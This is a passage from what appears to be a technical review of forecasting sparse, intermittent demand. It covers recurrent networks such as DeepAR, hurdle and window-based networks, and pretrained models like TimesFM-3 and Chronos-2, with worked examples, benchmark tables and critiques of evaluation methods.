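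## Recurrent and other neural networks trained on the series

A recurrent neural network learns its own summary of the past, whereas boosted trees can use only the summaries an analyst gives them, such as the number of months since the last demand. Learning a summary takes a lot of data, and a sparse series has little, so most networks for such series are global models, trained on many series at once.

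### How a recurrent network carries a state

A recurrent network's state is a set of numbers that it updates in every period. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used version, each memory cell follows two equations:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the content of the cell, g is the proposed new content and h is the cell's output. The gates f, i and o, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much old content the cell keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on. The network calculates g and the gates from the latest inputs and the previous outputs, using weights it learns in training.

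Simple exponential smoothing with a smoothing constant of 0.2 resembles an LSTM cell whose forget gate f is fixed at 0.8 and input gate i at 0.2. An LSTM can change its gates every month. With f at 1 and i at 0 in months without demand, a cell would hold its estimate of order size until the next order, as Croston's method does. Another cell could count the months since the last order. The network has to learn these rules from the data.

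### Why one sparse series is not enough

An LSTM layer with 20 cells and two inputs has 4 × 20 × (20 + 2 + 1) = 1,840 weights. A network of this size could fit all twelve months of the pump-seal series closely and still give a useless forecast for the thirteenth.

Even a high-volume series can be too short to train a neural network well. Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, studied one emergency department with about 85 visits a day. Their LSTM had layers of 64 and 32 cells, so it had at least 29,000 weights, and they trained it on 365 days of data at a time. Over 453 weekly forecasts, its MAE was 12.0 visits a day, against 9.6 for seasonal ARIMA, XGBoost and LightGBM. Missing inputs are unlikely to explain the LSTM's poor result, because the researchers built calendar and recent-volume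 inputs for the machine-learning models.

Global training gives the network far more data to learn from. A collection of 1,046 car parts, each with 42 months of history, provides almost 44,000 monthly values, although many of them are zeros.

### How DeepAR makes a forecast

DeepAR (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), developed at Amazon, is a global LSTM that forecasts a whole distribution. At each step, its inputs are the previous period's value, the series' age, the calendar and a product category. Users can add prices or promotions if they know them in advance. The network converts its output into the mean μ and shape α of a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + αμ².

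Training adjusts the weights to maximize the total log probability of the actual values. If the network forecasts a mean of 0.5 with α = 1, the probability is 67% for zero and 0.8% for four. Raising the mean to 1 increases the probability of four to 3.1% but lowers that of zero to 50%, so the better forecast depends on how often large orders follow similar histories. Salinas and colleagues cut many overlapping windows from each series. Some windows start before the product existed, with zeros for the missing periods, so that the network learns how new products behave.

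Like the smoothed count models, DeepAR forecasts several periods ahead by simulating future paths. It feeds each draw back into the network before making the next. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths per series. The path totals over a lead time give a distribution for total demand that reflects any tendency for busy weeks to follow each other. When the researchers shuffled the draws between paths to remove that dependence, the loss at the 90% quantile of a nine-week total rose by 10%.

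DeepAR can also use sampling to handle stockouts. It replaces an unobserved month with a draw from its own forecast and leaves that month out of the training score. This lets the model update its state through the gap without recording zero demand. Salinas and colleagues describe this procedure but do not report a test of it.

### Why scaling is awkward for counts

A network trains badly when one series averages 0.2 units and another 2,000. The usual remedy is to divide each series by its average, then multiply the forecast by that average. This can turn a count into a fraction, and a negative binomial distribution assigns zero probability to fractions.

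DeepAR therefore divides only the inputs and rescales the parameters of the distribution. Its scale factor ν is one plus the series' average. With o_μ and o_α for the network's raw outputs:

μ = ν log(1 + exp(o_μ))

α = log(1 + exp(o_α)) / √ν

Demand for the pump seal averaged 0.4 a month over its first ten months, so the scale factor ν is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The network receives an order of two as 2 / 1.4 = 1.43, and its forecast of 0.3 is multiplied by 1.4 to give a mean of 0.42 seals. The likelihood still uses the actual count of two.

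Adding one to the average in DeepAR's scale factor ν matters on sparse data. For a part that averages 0.05 units a month, dividing by the average alone would turn an order of four into 80, whereas dividing by ν turns it into 3.8. In their comparison of local and global models, Damato and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the mean of the non-zero values. Neither choice makes two series of different volume identical after scaling. If the raw outputs are equal, DeepAR's extra variance grows with ν to the power 1.5, so using it means accepting a fixed assumption about how noise grows with volume.

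DeepAR also picks training windows in proportion to ν, so an item selling 200 a week appears about 170 times as often as one selling 0.2. This helps with best sellers, which are few but account for most sales. A forecaster who cares mainly about low-volume items might prefer to sample all items equally.

Sparse series can also worsen the forecasts of faster-moving ones. *SPADE-S* (2025) describes a network that processes sparse series in a separate component. On one dataset, this lowered the 90% quantile loss for the three faster-moving groups by 10% to 15%. The paper attributes the improvement to products with zero sales no longer lowering the forecasts for other products.

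### What DeepAR gained

Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with earlier methods on 1,046 car parts and on two sets of weekly Amazon sales. The table gives quantile loss relative to the best earlier method in each column, averaged over the 50% and 90% quantiles and several lead times.

| Method | Car parts | Amazon, 39,700 items | Amazon, 534,884 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston (50% quantile only) | 1.97 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
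| ETS | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Snyder's negative binomial model | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| State-space model with covariates | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, normal distribution | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| LSTM, negative binomial, unscaled | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| DeepAR | **0.94** | **0.77** | **0.85** |

On the car parts data, the unscaled negative binomial LSTM only matched Snyder's local count model. The LSTM with a normal distribution was much worse than both, even though it scaled its inputs. Using a suitable distribution therefore seems to have mattered more on this dataset than using a recurrent network. Croston's score is misleading because the method forecasts the mean but was scored with the median loss.

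The gains on Amazon data are larger, but they are weaker evidence about slow items. The score divides total loss by total demand, so best sellers dominate it. DeepAR also used covariates that Croston's method, ETS and Snyder's model did not have. Its lead of 15% to 23% over the state-space model is the fairer comparison because that model also had covariates.

### Modelling the gaps between demands

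DeepAR takes a step in every period, so it may process dozens of zeros between orders. The deep renewal process in *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* takes a step only when demand occurs. It keeps Croston's separation of gaps and sizes but replaces exponential smoothing with an LSTM. The first ten months of the seal series become three steps, written here as (gap, size): (2, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 1). The network uses these steps to forecast the distributions of the next gap and the next size.

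In a renewal process, the gaps are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is geometric, the chance of demand is the same every month. A negative binomial distribution for the gap, shifted so that it starts at one, allows the chance to change with the time since the last order:

| Average gap of three months | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered orders (r = 0.5) | 45% | 32% | 29% |
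| Geometric (r = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Wearing part (r = 4) | 20% | 33% | 41% |

Each figure is the chance of an order in that month if none has arrived since the last order. In the LSTM, the average gap can also depend on earlier gaps and order sizes, since a customer who places a large order may wait longer before ordering again.

On real data, the results were mixed. The table takes the best version of each kind, using the test scores, which slightly flatters both.

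| Dataset | RMSSE, all zeros | RMSSE, no network | RMSSE, LSTM | 90% loss, no network | 90% loss, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carparts | 1.406 | 1.257 | **0.996** | 0.553 | **0.447** |
| Auto | 1.820 | **1.452** | 1.492 | **1.521** | 1.649 |
| RAF | **1.423** | 1.710 | 1.763 | **2.354** | 2.407 |
| UCI | 3.413 | **3.409** | 3.539 | 3.041 | **2.870** |
| M5, default settings | 1.730 | **1.323** | 1.369 | **0.661** | 0.666 |
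| M5, tuned | 1.730 | **1.323** | 1.328 | 0.661 | **0.638** |

The Carparts gain is surprisingly large for such sparse data. The smoothing methods used a fixed constant of 0.1 and the static methods could not follow a change in level, so some of the gain may come from weak competitors. On M5, tuning moved the networks from slightly behind at the 90% quantile to 3.5% ahead. The researchers did not tune the networks for the other four datasets, so those scores probably understate what LSTMs can do. Replacing daily totals with the exact time of each purchase, which only the UCI data allowed, gave no clear improvement.

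The choice of distribution can also hide what the network has learned. In one simulation, the gaps alternated between 4 and 16 periods and every order was for 10 units, so future demand was perfectly predictable. The LSTM's RMSE was 2.331, barely below Croston's 2.339. This is partly because a shifted negative binomial with a mean of 16 has a standard deviation of at least 3.9, so the model cannot forecast a gap of 16 with certainty.

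### Hurdle decoders

Switch-Hurdle, by Muşat and Căbuz, has an encoder that reads the last 56 days and a decoder that forecasts 28 days one at a time. In each of two encoder layers, a router sends each day's data to one of four small networks, or "experts". In the first layer, one expert received about two-thirds of the days without sales, and another received 94% of the sales spikes. The decoder uses the encoder's output, its own previous forecast and known future promotions and prices.

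For each day, the decoder outputs the chance of a sale, p, and a negative binomial distribution for its size. With NB(y) for the negative binomial probability:

P(0) = 1 − p

P(y) = p × NB(y) / [1 − NB(0)] for y > 0

Dividing by 1 − NB(0) removes the distribution's own zeros. If p = 0.3 and the negative binomial has a mean of 4 and α = 0.5, the average sale is 4.5 units and the overall mean is 1.35.

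The table gives WAPE on the same sample of eMAG series used earlier for the classical baselines. The first column shows results for networks trained on likelihood, and the second for networks trained on an objective that includes absolute error.

| Network | Likelihood | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 121.1% | 92.8% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 80.2% | 61.9% |
| DeepAR | 79.3% | 66.4% |
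| Switch-Hurdle | **74.7%** | **57.0%** |

Changing DeepAR's training objective lowered WAPE by 16%, whereas replacing DeepAR with Switch-Hurdle under the likelihood objective lowered it by 6%. This matches theory, because the median forecast minimizes expected WAPE. The best networks also had a much lower WAPE than Croston's method (93.2%), but Croston's method used no promotion or price data.

Muşat and Căbuz call Switch-Hurdle's M5 result state of the art. Its weighted RMSSE was 0.631, better than DeepAR's 0.790. But in the M5 competition, the exponential smoothing benchmark scored 0.671 and the winner, which used boosted trees, scored 0.520. Switch-Hurdle's error was therefore 6% lower than the benchmark's and much higher than the winner's. Its MASE on M5 is 0.899 in the main results and 0.863 in the tests of individual components, and this difference is larger than the one between Switch-Hurdle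 and the Temporal Fusion Transformer. None of those tests removes the hurdle part, so they do not measure its contribution.

### Networks that read a window at once

DLinear, TiDE and PatchTST have no recurrent state. DLinear splits a window of past values into a moving average and the remainder, applies a linear formula to each and adds the results. TiDE (Time-series Dense Encoder) uses feed-forward layers to compress the window into a short summary and then expand that into a forecast for the whole horizon. PatchTST is a transformer, a network that learns how much each part of its input should influence every other part. It first cuts the series into short patches, which reduces computation.

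Damato and colleagues tested versions of DLinear and TiDE that output the distributions for all future periods at once, and a version of PatchTST that samples one step at a time, as DeepAR does.

### The 2026 comparison of local and global models

Damato and colleagues tested these networks on M5, UCI, Auto, Carparts and RAF, more than 42,000 series in all. They also tested a plain feed-forward network, a larger transformer called Autoformer, and LightGBM. They paired each global model with each of three output distributions and trained every pairing ten times from different random starting points. The local models were the historical distribution, iETS, GAS-NB, TweedieGP and Markov Walk (MARWAL in the *fable.intermittent* benchmark).

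They measured RMSSE and the quantile loss at five levels from 50% to 99%, dividing each series' quantile loss by that of the historical distribution on the training data. The table shows how much worse each network was than TiDE, averaged over all six scores. The three numbers in each cell are for the negative binomial, hurdle and Tweedie outputs. A negative number means the network beat TiDE. The last row gives the historical distribution's average score for scale.

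| Model | M5 | UCI | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.00, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.59 | −0.04, 0.14, −0.06 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 |
| DLinear | −0.01, −0.01, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.43 | −0.04, 0.24, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| DeepAR | 0.00, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.37, 0.07, 0.36 | −0.11, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.00 |
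| PatchTST | −0.02, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.32, 0.27, 0.56 | 0.28, 0.48, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.15 |
| *Historical distribution's score* | *1.45* | *3.55* | *1.79* | *1.18* | *1.18* |

TiDE was the best network overall, though with a negative binomial output DLinear matched or slightly beat it on four datasets. DeepAR and PatchTST were usually worse and slower, even though they received dates, series labels and extra lagged values that TiDE and DLinear did not. On the smaller datasets, large models other than PatchTST generally took two to ten times as long as simple ones. Autoformer was the slowest, and its accuracy varied widely between runs.

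LightGBM's results also varied widely between runs, and its Tweedie version failed numerically on M5. LightGBM was at a disadvantage because the software could not rescale the distribution's parameters, so it had to learn from raw counts. The scale of a tree's inputs hardly matters, but the scale of its output does, because every series that reaches the same leaf receives the same adjustment, whether it sells one unit at a time or hundreds. However, LightGBM was tuned by searching over 100 combinations of settings, while the networks used sensible defaults.

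The large networks were at a disadvantage because their forecast distributions came from 200 sampled paths, compared with 10,000 samples for TiDE and DLinear. With 200 samples, only two lie above the estimated 99% quantile, so its true coverage varies by about 0.7 percentage points either way. Some of DeepAR's loss at that level may therefore be sampling error.

With TiDE, the choice of output distribution changed scores by at most 0.05 at the median. At the 99% quantile, the Tweedie output had a lower loss than the negative binomial on every dataset, by 0.13 on M5, 0.23 on RAF and 0.97 on UCI. The hurdle output was better than the Tweedie on Auto.

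The next table gives the losses of three local models at the 50%, 90% and 99% quantiles.

| Dataset | Historical distribution | iETS | TweedieGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.84, 1.54, 1.24 | 1.74, 1.31, 1.39 | 1.75, 1.25, 1.17 |
| UCI | 3.07, 3.20, 7.06 | 3.08, 3.23, 7.18 | 3.08, 3.18, 7.07 |
| Auto | 1.19, 1.48, 4.16 | 1.19, 1.48, 3.10 | 1.19, 1.42, 2.62 |
| Carparts | 1.07, 1.19, 1.79 | 1.03, 1.11, 2.92 | 1.05, 1.09, 1.54 |
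| RAF | 1.00, 1.10, 2.12 | 1.00, 1.08, 2.61 | 1.00, 1.15, 2.10 |

TiDE with a Tweedie output beat the local models on every score on M5, and both TiDE and DLinear beat them at every quantile on Carparts. On the other datasets, the two networks generally led at the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles. TweedieGP was competitive at the 99% quantile, but it took about ten times as long to run. Local models beat DLinear on RMSSE on three of the five datasets.

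RAF was the main exception. Damato and colleagues report that the historical distribution was best on RAF by RMSSE and at the 80% and 90% quantiles, although iETS scored slightly better at 90% in their own results. This may be partly because the networks used a 36-month window, in which a typical RAF part has demand three or four times, while the historical distribution used all 72 months of training data. When a part's demand level is steady, discarding half of its orders loses useful information.

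The study supports trying a small global network before a large one. Its evidence that TiDE beats local models is somewhat weaker, because Damato and colleagues chose the two networks for that comparison after seeing their test scores, which favours the networks. The ten runs also share one test period per dataset, so the significance tests can show whether a result depends on the random starting point, but not whether TiDE would win in other months.

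### Weekly shipments of labels

Few studies test a Croston-type method, boosted trees and a recurrent network on the same sparse series. *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series* (Mścisz, 2026) tests all three on 1,200 products from a label manufacturer. On average, 91% of the weeks in a series had no shipments. The series are sparse but not low-volume, since the median week with demand had 26,000 units.

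Every model used only past shipments, except that LightGBM also used a product label. Croston's method, TSB and ADIDA used the whole history, DeepAR used the last 52 weeks, and LightGBM used selected lags and averages from up to 52 weeks back. The table shows averages over three successive 13-week tests. Weighted RMSSE weights each product by volume, and the last column compares the total forecast for each 13-week period with actual demand.

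| Method | Weighted RMSSE | MASE | WAPE of 13-week totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero forecast | **0.247** | **0.14** | 100% |
| DeepAR | 0.248 | 0.19 | 102% |
| LightGBM, one global model | 0.259 | 0.28 | **77%** |
| TSB | 0.283 | 0.28 | 106% |
| ADIDA | 0.303 | 0.35 | 131% |
| LightGBM, one model per product | 0.362 | 0.34 | 136% |
| Historical mean | 0.419 | 0.75 | 263% |
| Croston | 0.620 | 13.57 | 752% |

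DeepAR came second by accident. In the first test, it forecast between 12.58 and 12.66 units a week for every product, which is practically zero on this scale. Mścisz treats this as a failed fit, possibly caused by a lack of tuning. The near-identical forecasts also suggest a problem with scaling. DeepAR multiplies each forecast by a factor based on the product's average, so to produce them the network would have had to cancel that factor almost exactly for every product. The result is almost no evidence about recurrent networks in general.

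Croston's method failed because it kept forecasting demand for products whose demand had stopped. Of the 1,200 products, 722 had no shipments in any test period, but the method forecast a median of 5,801 units a week for them. Weeks without demand account for 91% of its total absolute error.

The clearest gain came from pooling. The global LightGBM had a weighted RMSSE 29% lower than separate LightGBM models with the same settings and inputs, apart from the product label. Its advantage over TSB was less certain, because TSB had the lower MASE in two of the three tests. For 13-week totals, LightGBM's WAPE was 72% for products with under 90% zeros and 145% for the rest, so the all-zero forecast was better for the sparser group. Mścisz warns that the 90% boundary is arbitrary.

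Pooling does not always help trees. Mścisz also describes an earlier comparison of 18 methods on 3,300 products from a Greek retailer, in which local trees beat global ones. On the 710 sparser series, SBA was statistically indistinguishable from the two best methods, both local trees.

### Calls, crime and hospital admissions

Outside retail and manufacturing, many comparisons leave out statistical, machine-learning or deep models. *Lessons Learned Applying Deep Learning Approaches to Forecasting Complex Seasonal Behavior* (2023) forecast call volumes one day ahead over 60 days but reports no results for boosted trees. WAPE rose as volume fell for all methods. Two recurrent networks simpler than the LSTM slightly outperformed seasonal smoothing and a statistical arrival model on most low-volume groups, most clearly on the three smallest. The LSTM had very large errors on many high-volume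 groups.

Wang and Sun (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Crime Prediction With Spatial Temporal Multivariate Graph Neural Networks*, forecast crime by combining a network that shares information between places with a zero-inflated negative binomial output. They report better accuracy than existing models. Comparing this network with a local model would change both the model and the information, because the network also uses data from other areas. *Leveraging transfer learning with deep learning for crime prediction* found that a bidirectional LSTM had the lowest errors across Chicago's 22 districts, but districts that size record far too many crimes a month to be low-volume.

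Hospital admissions are a closer test. The benchmark site Wizwand lists January 2026 results for patients with complex conditions, including its page *Demand Forecasting on Major complexity admissions Neurology (test)* and matching pages for Psychiatry, Surgery and Other wards. Besides the listed MAEs, the table also gives estimates of the average count that would produce the seasonal naive method's MAE if admissions were Poisson, and of the lowest MAE possible at that average.

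| Ward | Estimated average | Poisson floor | SARIMAX | XGBoost | LSTM | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Psychiatry | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Surgery | 2.5 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.73 |
| Other | 3.0 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.90 |

All three models are close to the lowest achievable error on every ward. The LSTM's MAE is at most 8% above SARIMAX's, whereas in the busy emergency department studied by Huang and colleagues, the LSTM's MAE was 25% above seasonal ARIMA's. The wards' low counts probably obscure differences between the models that would appear at higher volumes.

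On the neurology ward, SARIMAX and the LSTM both have a MAPE of exactly 100%, so both may have forecast zero throughout. An all-zero forecast gets that score when the calculation skips periods without admissions, and its MAE would equal the average count, which is about 0.28 on this ward. The seasonal naive method has the worst MAE on the ward but the best MAPE, at 78%.

Wizwand does not list the models' inputs, so it is unclear whether all three had the same information. If one model had extra inputs, they gave it no visible advantage at these volumes.

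## Pretrained forecasting models

The networks in the previous section learned from the series they forecast, or from others in the same collection. A pretrained model instead relies on what it learned from other collections, which could in principle make up for the data a sparse series lacks. But this can help only if the few events in the series are enough to show which of the patterns learned in pretraining it resembles.

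### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. It has 330 million weights, and its developers trained it on more than a trillion time points, according to Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*. It forecasts a series in four steps:

1. Normalise the series, so that items selling two units and 2,000 units have similar scales.
2. Cut it into patches of 32 periods and convert each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
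3. Add blank patches for the future periods and pass everything through 20 transformer layers, which fill in the blanks using the earlier patches.
4. Convert the result into nine quantiles for each future period, from 10% to 90%, and reverse the normalisation.

The first ten months of the pump-seal series have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.66. If normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a month without demand becomes −0.6 and an order of two becomes 2.4. Ten months fill less than a third of a patch. The software fills the rest with zeros and masks this padding so that the model does not treat it as months without demand.

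Normalisation turns zero into an ordinary value that differs between parts (−0.6 for the seal), and the forecast quantiles can be fractional or slightly negative. The next section describes how a change to normalisation in Chronos-2, Amazon's pretrained model, affected service.

Chronos-2 has 120 million weights and returns quantiles for many future periods at once. The original Chronos models convert each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and forecast the probabilities of the next token, as a language model does. Other models, such as Sundial, draw random samples of future values.

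TimesFM-3 can also use other series and known future events. In Jain and Sen's illustration, adding a promotion schedule raises the sales forecast by about 20% on promotion days. The studies of sparse series below gave the models only past values, so they do not test this ability.

Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks, but such benchmarks contain little sparse data. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) examined one of the three, GIFT-Eval, and found that only 24% of its forecast windows had at least 40% zeros. Windows with at least 80% zeros held about 4% of the values but only 0.3% of the total volume, and GIFT-Eval scales its CRPS by total volume. A model could therefore forecast sparse series badly and still rank highly.

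### What the median leaves out

TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 use the median as their point forecast, which is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%. Even a perfect model that forecasts the median would predict zero both for a day with a 1% chance of a sale and for a day with a 49% chance.

In the worked example used for the accuracy measures, where demand has a 0.3 chance of occurring and averages 1.5 per period, the nine correct quantiles are seven zeros, a four and a six. Their average is 1.1, which is much closer to the mean than the median of zero is. It is still too low, partly because it leaves out everything above the 90% quantile. TimesFM-3 also does not provide the 99% quantile, which a stockkeeper may need.

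### TimesFM-3 on simulated demand

The worked example comes from the simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, which had 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods). The simulation compared TimesFM-3 with other methods, including general-purpose statistical methods, six Croston-type methods and four other pretrained models. Each range in the table covers the four lengths. Bias and quantile loss are divided by the naive forecast's average error, and quantile loss is calculated without the factor of 2.

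| Method | MASE | Bias | RMSSE | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero forecast | **0.668–0.718** | −0.72 to −0.67 | 0.785–0.825 | – |
| Historical distribution | 0.924–0.975 | −0.07 to −0.02 | **0.692**–0.744 | **0.282**–0.314 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | −0.67 to −0.57 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.694–0.760 | 0.288–0.325 |
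| Chronos-2, median | 0.681–0.750 | −0.66 to −0.63 | 0.776–0.808 | 0.290–0.323 |
| SBA | 0.921–1.025 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.694–0.763 | – |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | −0.05 to −0.03 | 0.698–0.765 | 0.341–0.380 |

Before making any forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues planned to compare TimesFM-3 only with the general-purpose methods. Its MASE was 22% to 26% lower than that of the best general-purpose method, and it also beat all six Croston-type methods at every length. However, the all-zero forecast, which they added later, had an even lower MASE. TimesFM-3's bias was almost as large as that of the all-zero forecast, so a planner who ordered stock to its point forecast would have kept running out.

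Averaging the quantiles removed nearly all of this bias without changing the model, and made TimesFM-3 about as accurate as the historical mean on RMSSE. Its predictive distribution was also close to the historical distribution, although the historical quantiles had a slightly lower loss at every length.

TimesFM-3's quantile loss was 3.5% higher than the historical distribution's with 24 periods of history and 1.7% higher with 200, although pretraining should help most when the history is short. Even on short series, pretraining could not have helped much, because estimating the mean from 24 periods adds only about 4% to the expected squared error. A model given the true mean could therefore lower the RMSE by only about 2%.

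The simulated process also suits simple benchmarks unusually well. Demand is independent across periods and its distribution never changes, so the order of past values contains no information, and the historical distribution uses all the information in the series. A model that responds to apparent runs or cycles can only add error. The count model iETS can represent changing demand, but the fitted models had a constant probability of demand for 791 of 797 series, and iETS had about the same quantile loss as the historical distribution.

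Real demand often changes. On TinyM5, smoothing the mean lowered the RMSSE by 7.7% compared with the historical distribution, and a pretrained model might achieve a similar gain. The simulation cannot test that, but it shows that the pretrained models rarely found patterns where none existed.

TimesFM-3 was more useful on the study's other processes, which were not sparse, so its poor result on intermittent demand does not reflect a general weakness. Across all nine processes and four series lengths, its MASE was never more than 31% above that of the best method in the original comparison, whereas every statistical method had a MASE at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. With two years of monthly data from a seasonal ARIMA process, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.32, compared with 2.28 for automatic ARIMA and 1.03 for seasonal naive. With at least four years of data, automatic ARIMA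 beat TimesFM-3 by 21% to 24%.

### Forecasting which periods will have events

Some decisions depend on when demand occurs rather than how much there is. For example, a technician's visit may cost the same whether a customer needs one part or five. Schoess and von Wangenheim tested whether 12 pretrained models could rank the next 64 days or hours by how likely each was to have any event. Each model received one year of daily values or two weeks of hourly values.

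They scored the rankings with average precision. Suppose a four-day window has sales on two days, and a model ranks those days first and third. The top-ranked day had sales, so precision at rank one is 1. Two of the top three days had sales, so precision at rank three is 0.67. Average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83.

A random order would score 0.68 on average in this example, so the study corrects for chance:

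skill = (average precision − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Here the skill is (0.83 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.48. A perfect ranking scores one, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Flat forecasts, such as those from Croston's method and TSB, also score zero, however well they estimate the average rate.

The models had to beat a simple reference that needs no fitted model, such as average past sales for each day of the week. The researchers chose the reference that performed best on validation data. The table shows the skill of that reference, the best of the 12 point forecasts, and two kinds of trained classifier, which the next subsection explains. The columns headed "best" use test scores, so they slightly overstate skill.

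| Dataset | Zeros | Simple reference | Best point forecast | Best linear classifier on model features | LightGBM on raw history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon customers' purchases | 88% | 0.008 | 0.010 | **0.014** | 0.009 |
| Favorita grocery sales | 46% | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.194 | **0.196** |
| M5 | 64% | 0.043 | 0.056 | **0.076** | 0.064 |
| New York taxi pickups | 74% | 0.185 | 0.216 | **0.235** | 0.224 |
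| Wikipedia page views | 66% | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.073 | **0.177** |

No point forecast beat the reference by more than 0.031. A second measure is based on the share of event and non-event pairs that a model orders correctly. On this measure, the median score of the 12 models was below the reference on every dataset.

Forecasting the median explains only part of this. Outside the Amazon data, the seven models that report medians forecast almost zero for all 64 periods in 11% to 54% of windows, even though every window contained an event. The other five models did so in at most 2% of windows, but they improved on the reference no more than the seven did.

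As in the simulation, averaging the quantiles helped, improving the rankings in 27 of 35 comparisons and raising the largest gain over the reference from 0.031 to 0.057. Estimating the chance of an event from the same quantiles made the rankings worse in 48 of 50 comparisons, partly because the estimate gives the same score to every period whose 10% quantile is above zero, so it cannot rank those periods against each other.

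### Training a classifier on the models' internal features

The researchers then tested whether six of the models contained information about events that was missing from their forecasts. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the values the model computes just before its forecast. The classifier learned from up to 100,000 windows labelled with the periods that had events. It ranked events better than the same model's point forecast in 29 of 30 cases.

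The classifier was trained on event labels that the forecast did not use, so the two differ in information as well as output. A fairer test compares the classifiers on model features with a logistic regression trained on the raw history and the same labels. The classifiers beat the regression in 22 of 30 cases, including all six on the taxi data. The taxi result is weaker than it looks, because retraining the regression on data from the test year raised its skill by about as much as the classifiers' typical lead.

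Another control replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained a new classifier on the resulting features. The pretrained features were better in 26 of 30 cases. All four exceptions involved one model, Timer. Pretraining therefore helped on most datasets, although random networks also produced features that ranked events fairly well.

LightGBM, trained on the same labels and raw history, was harder to beat. The best linear classifiers beat it by at most 0.012 on Amazon, M5 and the taxi data, and almost matched it on Favorita. LightGBM was far ahead on Wikipedia, but 68% of the zeros in that test were missing records, not days without views. In windows with no missing days, its typical lead over the classifiers fell from 0.115 to 0.039. LightGBM had no price, promotion or calendar inputs, so a retailer could probably build a stronger version.

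The differences are small in practical terms. If a planner picks the eight days that a method ranks highest in each 64-day M5 window, the picks include an average of 3.18 days with sales for the reference, 3.16 for the best point forecast, 3.22 for LightGBM and 3.27 for the best classifier. Random picks would include 2.87 on average, and perfect picks 7.37. Replacing the best point forecast with the best classifier therefore adds about one sales day every nine windows.

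### When a better output can help

Both studies show that the usual point forecast leaves out information contained in the model's quantiles. Averaging the quantiles needs no new training, so anyone who wants expected demand from TimesFM-3 or Chronos-2 should try it before judging the model.

A better output cannot help if the history contains no pattern. In the simulation, every future period has the same chance of demand, so even a forecaster who knew the process could not rank the periods better than chance. The Amazon purchases are nearly as hard to predict. No method's skill exceeded 0.014, and the best method's top eight days contained fewer than 0.1 more events than expected by chance.

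M5 and Favorita contain a pattern that the median forecasts partly miss. But a firm with enough data to train a classifier on a pretrained model's features can also train LightGBM, which did about as well on sales data. Pretrained models should be more valuable to a firm with few series, a case the event study did not test. That study also excluded windows with no events and did not score forecasts of the size of demand. Neither study therefore shows whether a pretrained model forecasts the mean or a high quantile of real sparse demand better than the historical distribution does.

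### When test data were in the training data

Developers collect pretraining data from the same public archives that researchers use for benchmarks, so a model may have trained on the values it later has to forecast, or on closely related series from the same dates. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an early version of TimesFM seems to have been trained on a traffic dataset from its own test benchmark. Ebrahim and colleagues cite the paper's finding that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from the training data of all 22 models it examined.

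Some rankings are now meant to exclude contaminated models. For example, IBM Research reports its models' places on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard among models "without data leakage". Leakage is difficult to check for because a model's training datasets may be listed in different places across its paper, appendix and source code.

Contamination could affect the event-ranking results. The two best point forecasts on M5 came from Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5, whose developers disclose training sources that overlap with M5. These models beat the reference by 0.013 and 0.010, while the best model whose developers say they excluded M5 beat it by 0.002. This is weak evidence of contamination, since three other models with overlapping sources did no better than that model. On Wikipedia, some models may have trained on the exact windows in the test, yet the largest gain over the reference was 0.006.

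*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) measures the effect more directly, using daily rainfall records. These are not counts, but about 73% of the days were dry. The study compares 299 windows from the training files of the original Chronos models with 300 windows from the same years, recorded at nearby gauges that were not in those files.

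MASE, the usual accuracy measure, could not have detected any benefit. Most median forecasts were zero, so one Chronos model had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same as an all-zero forecast. The evaluation therefore used the models' own training loss, which scores the probabilities they assign to the actual values.

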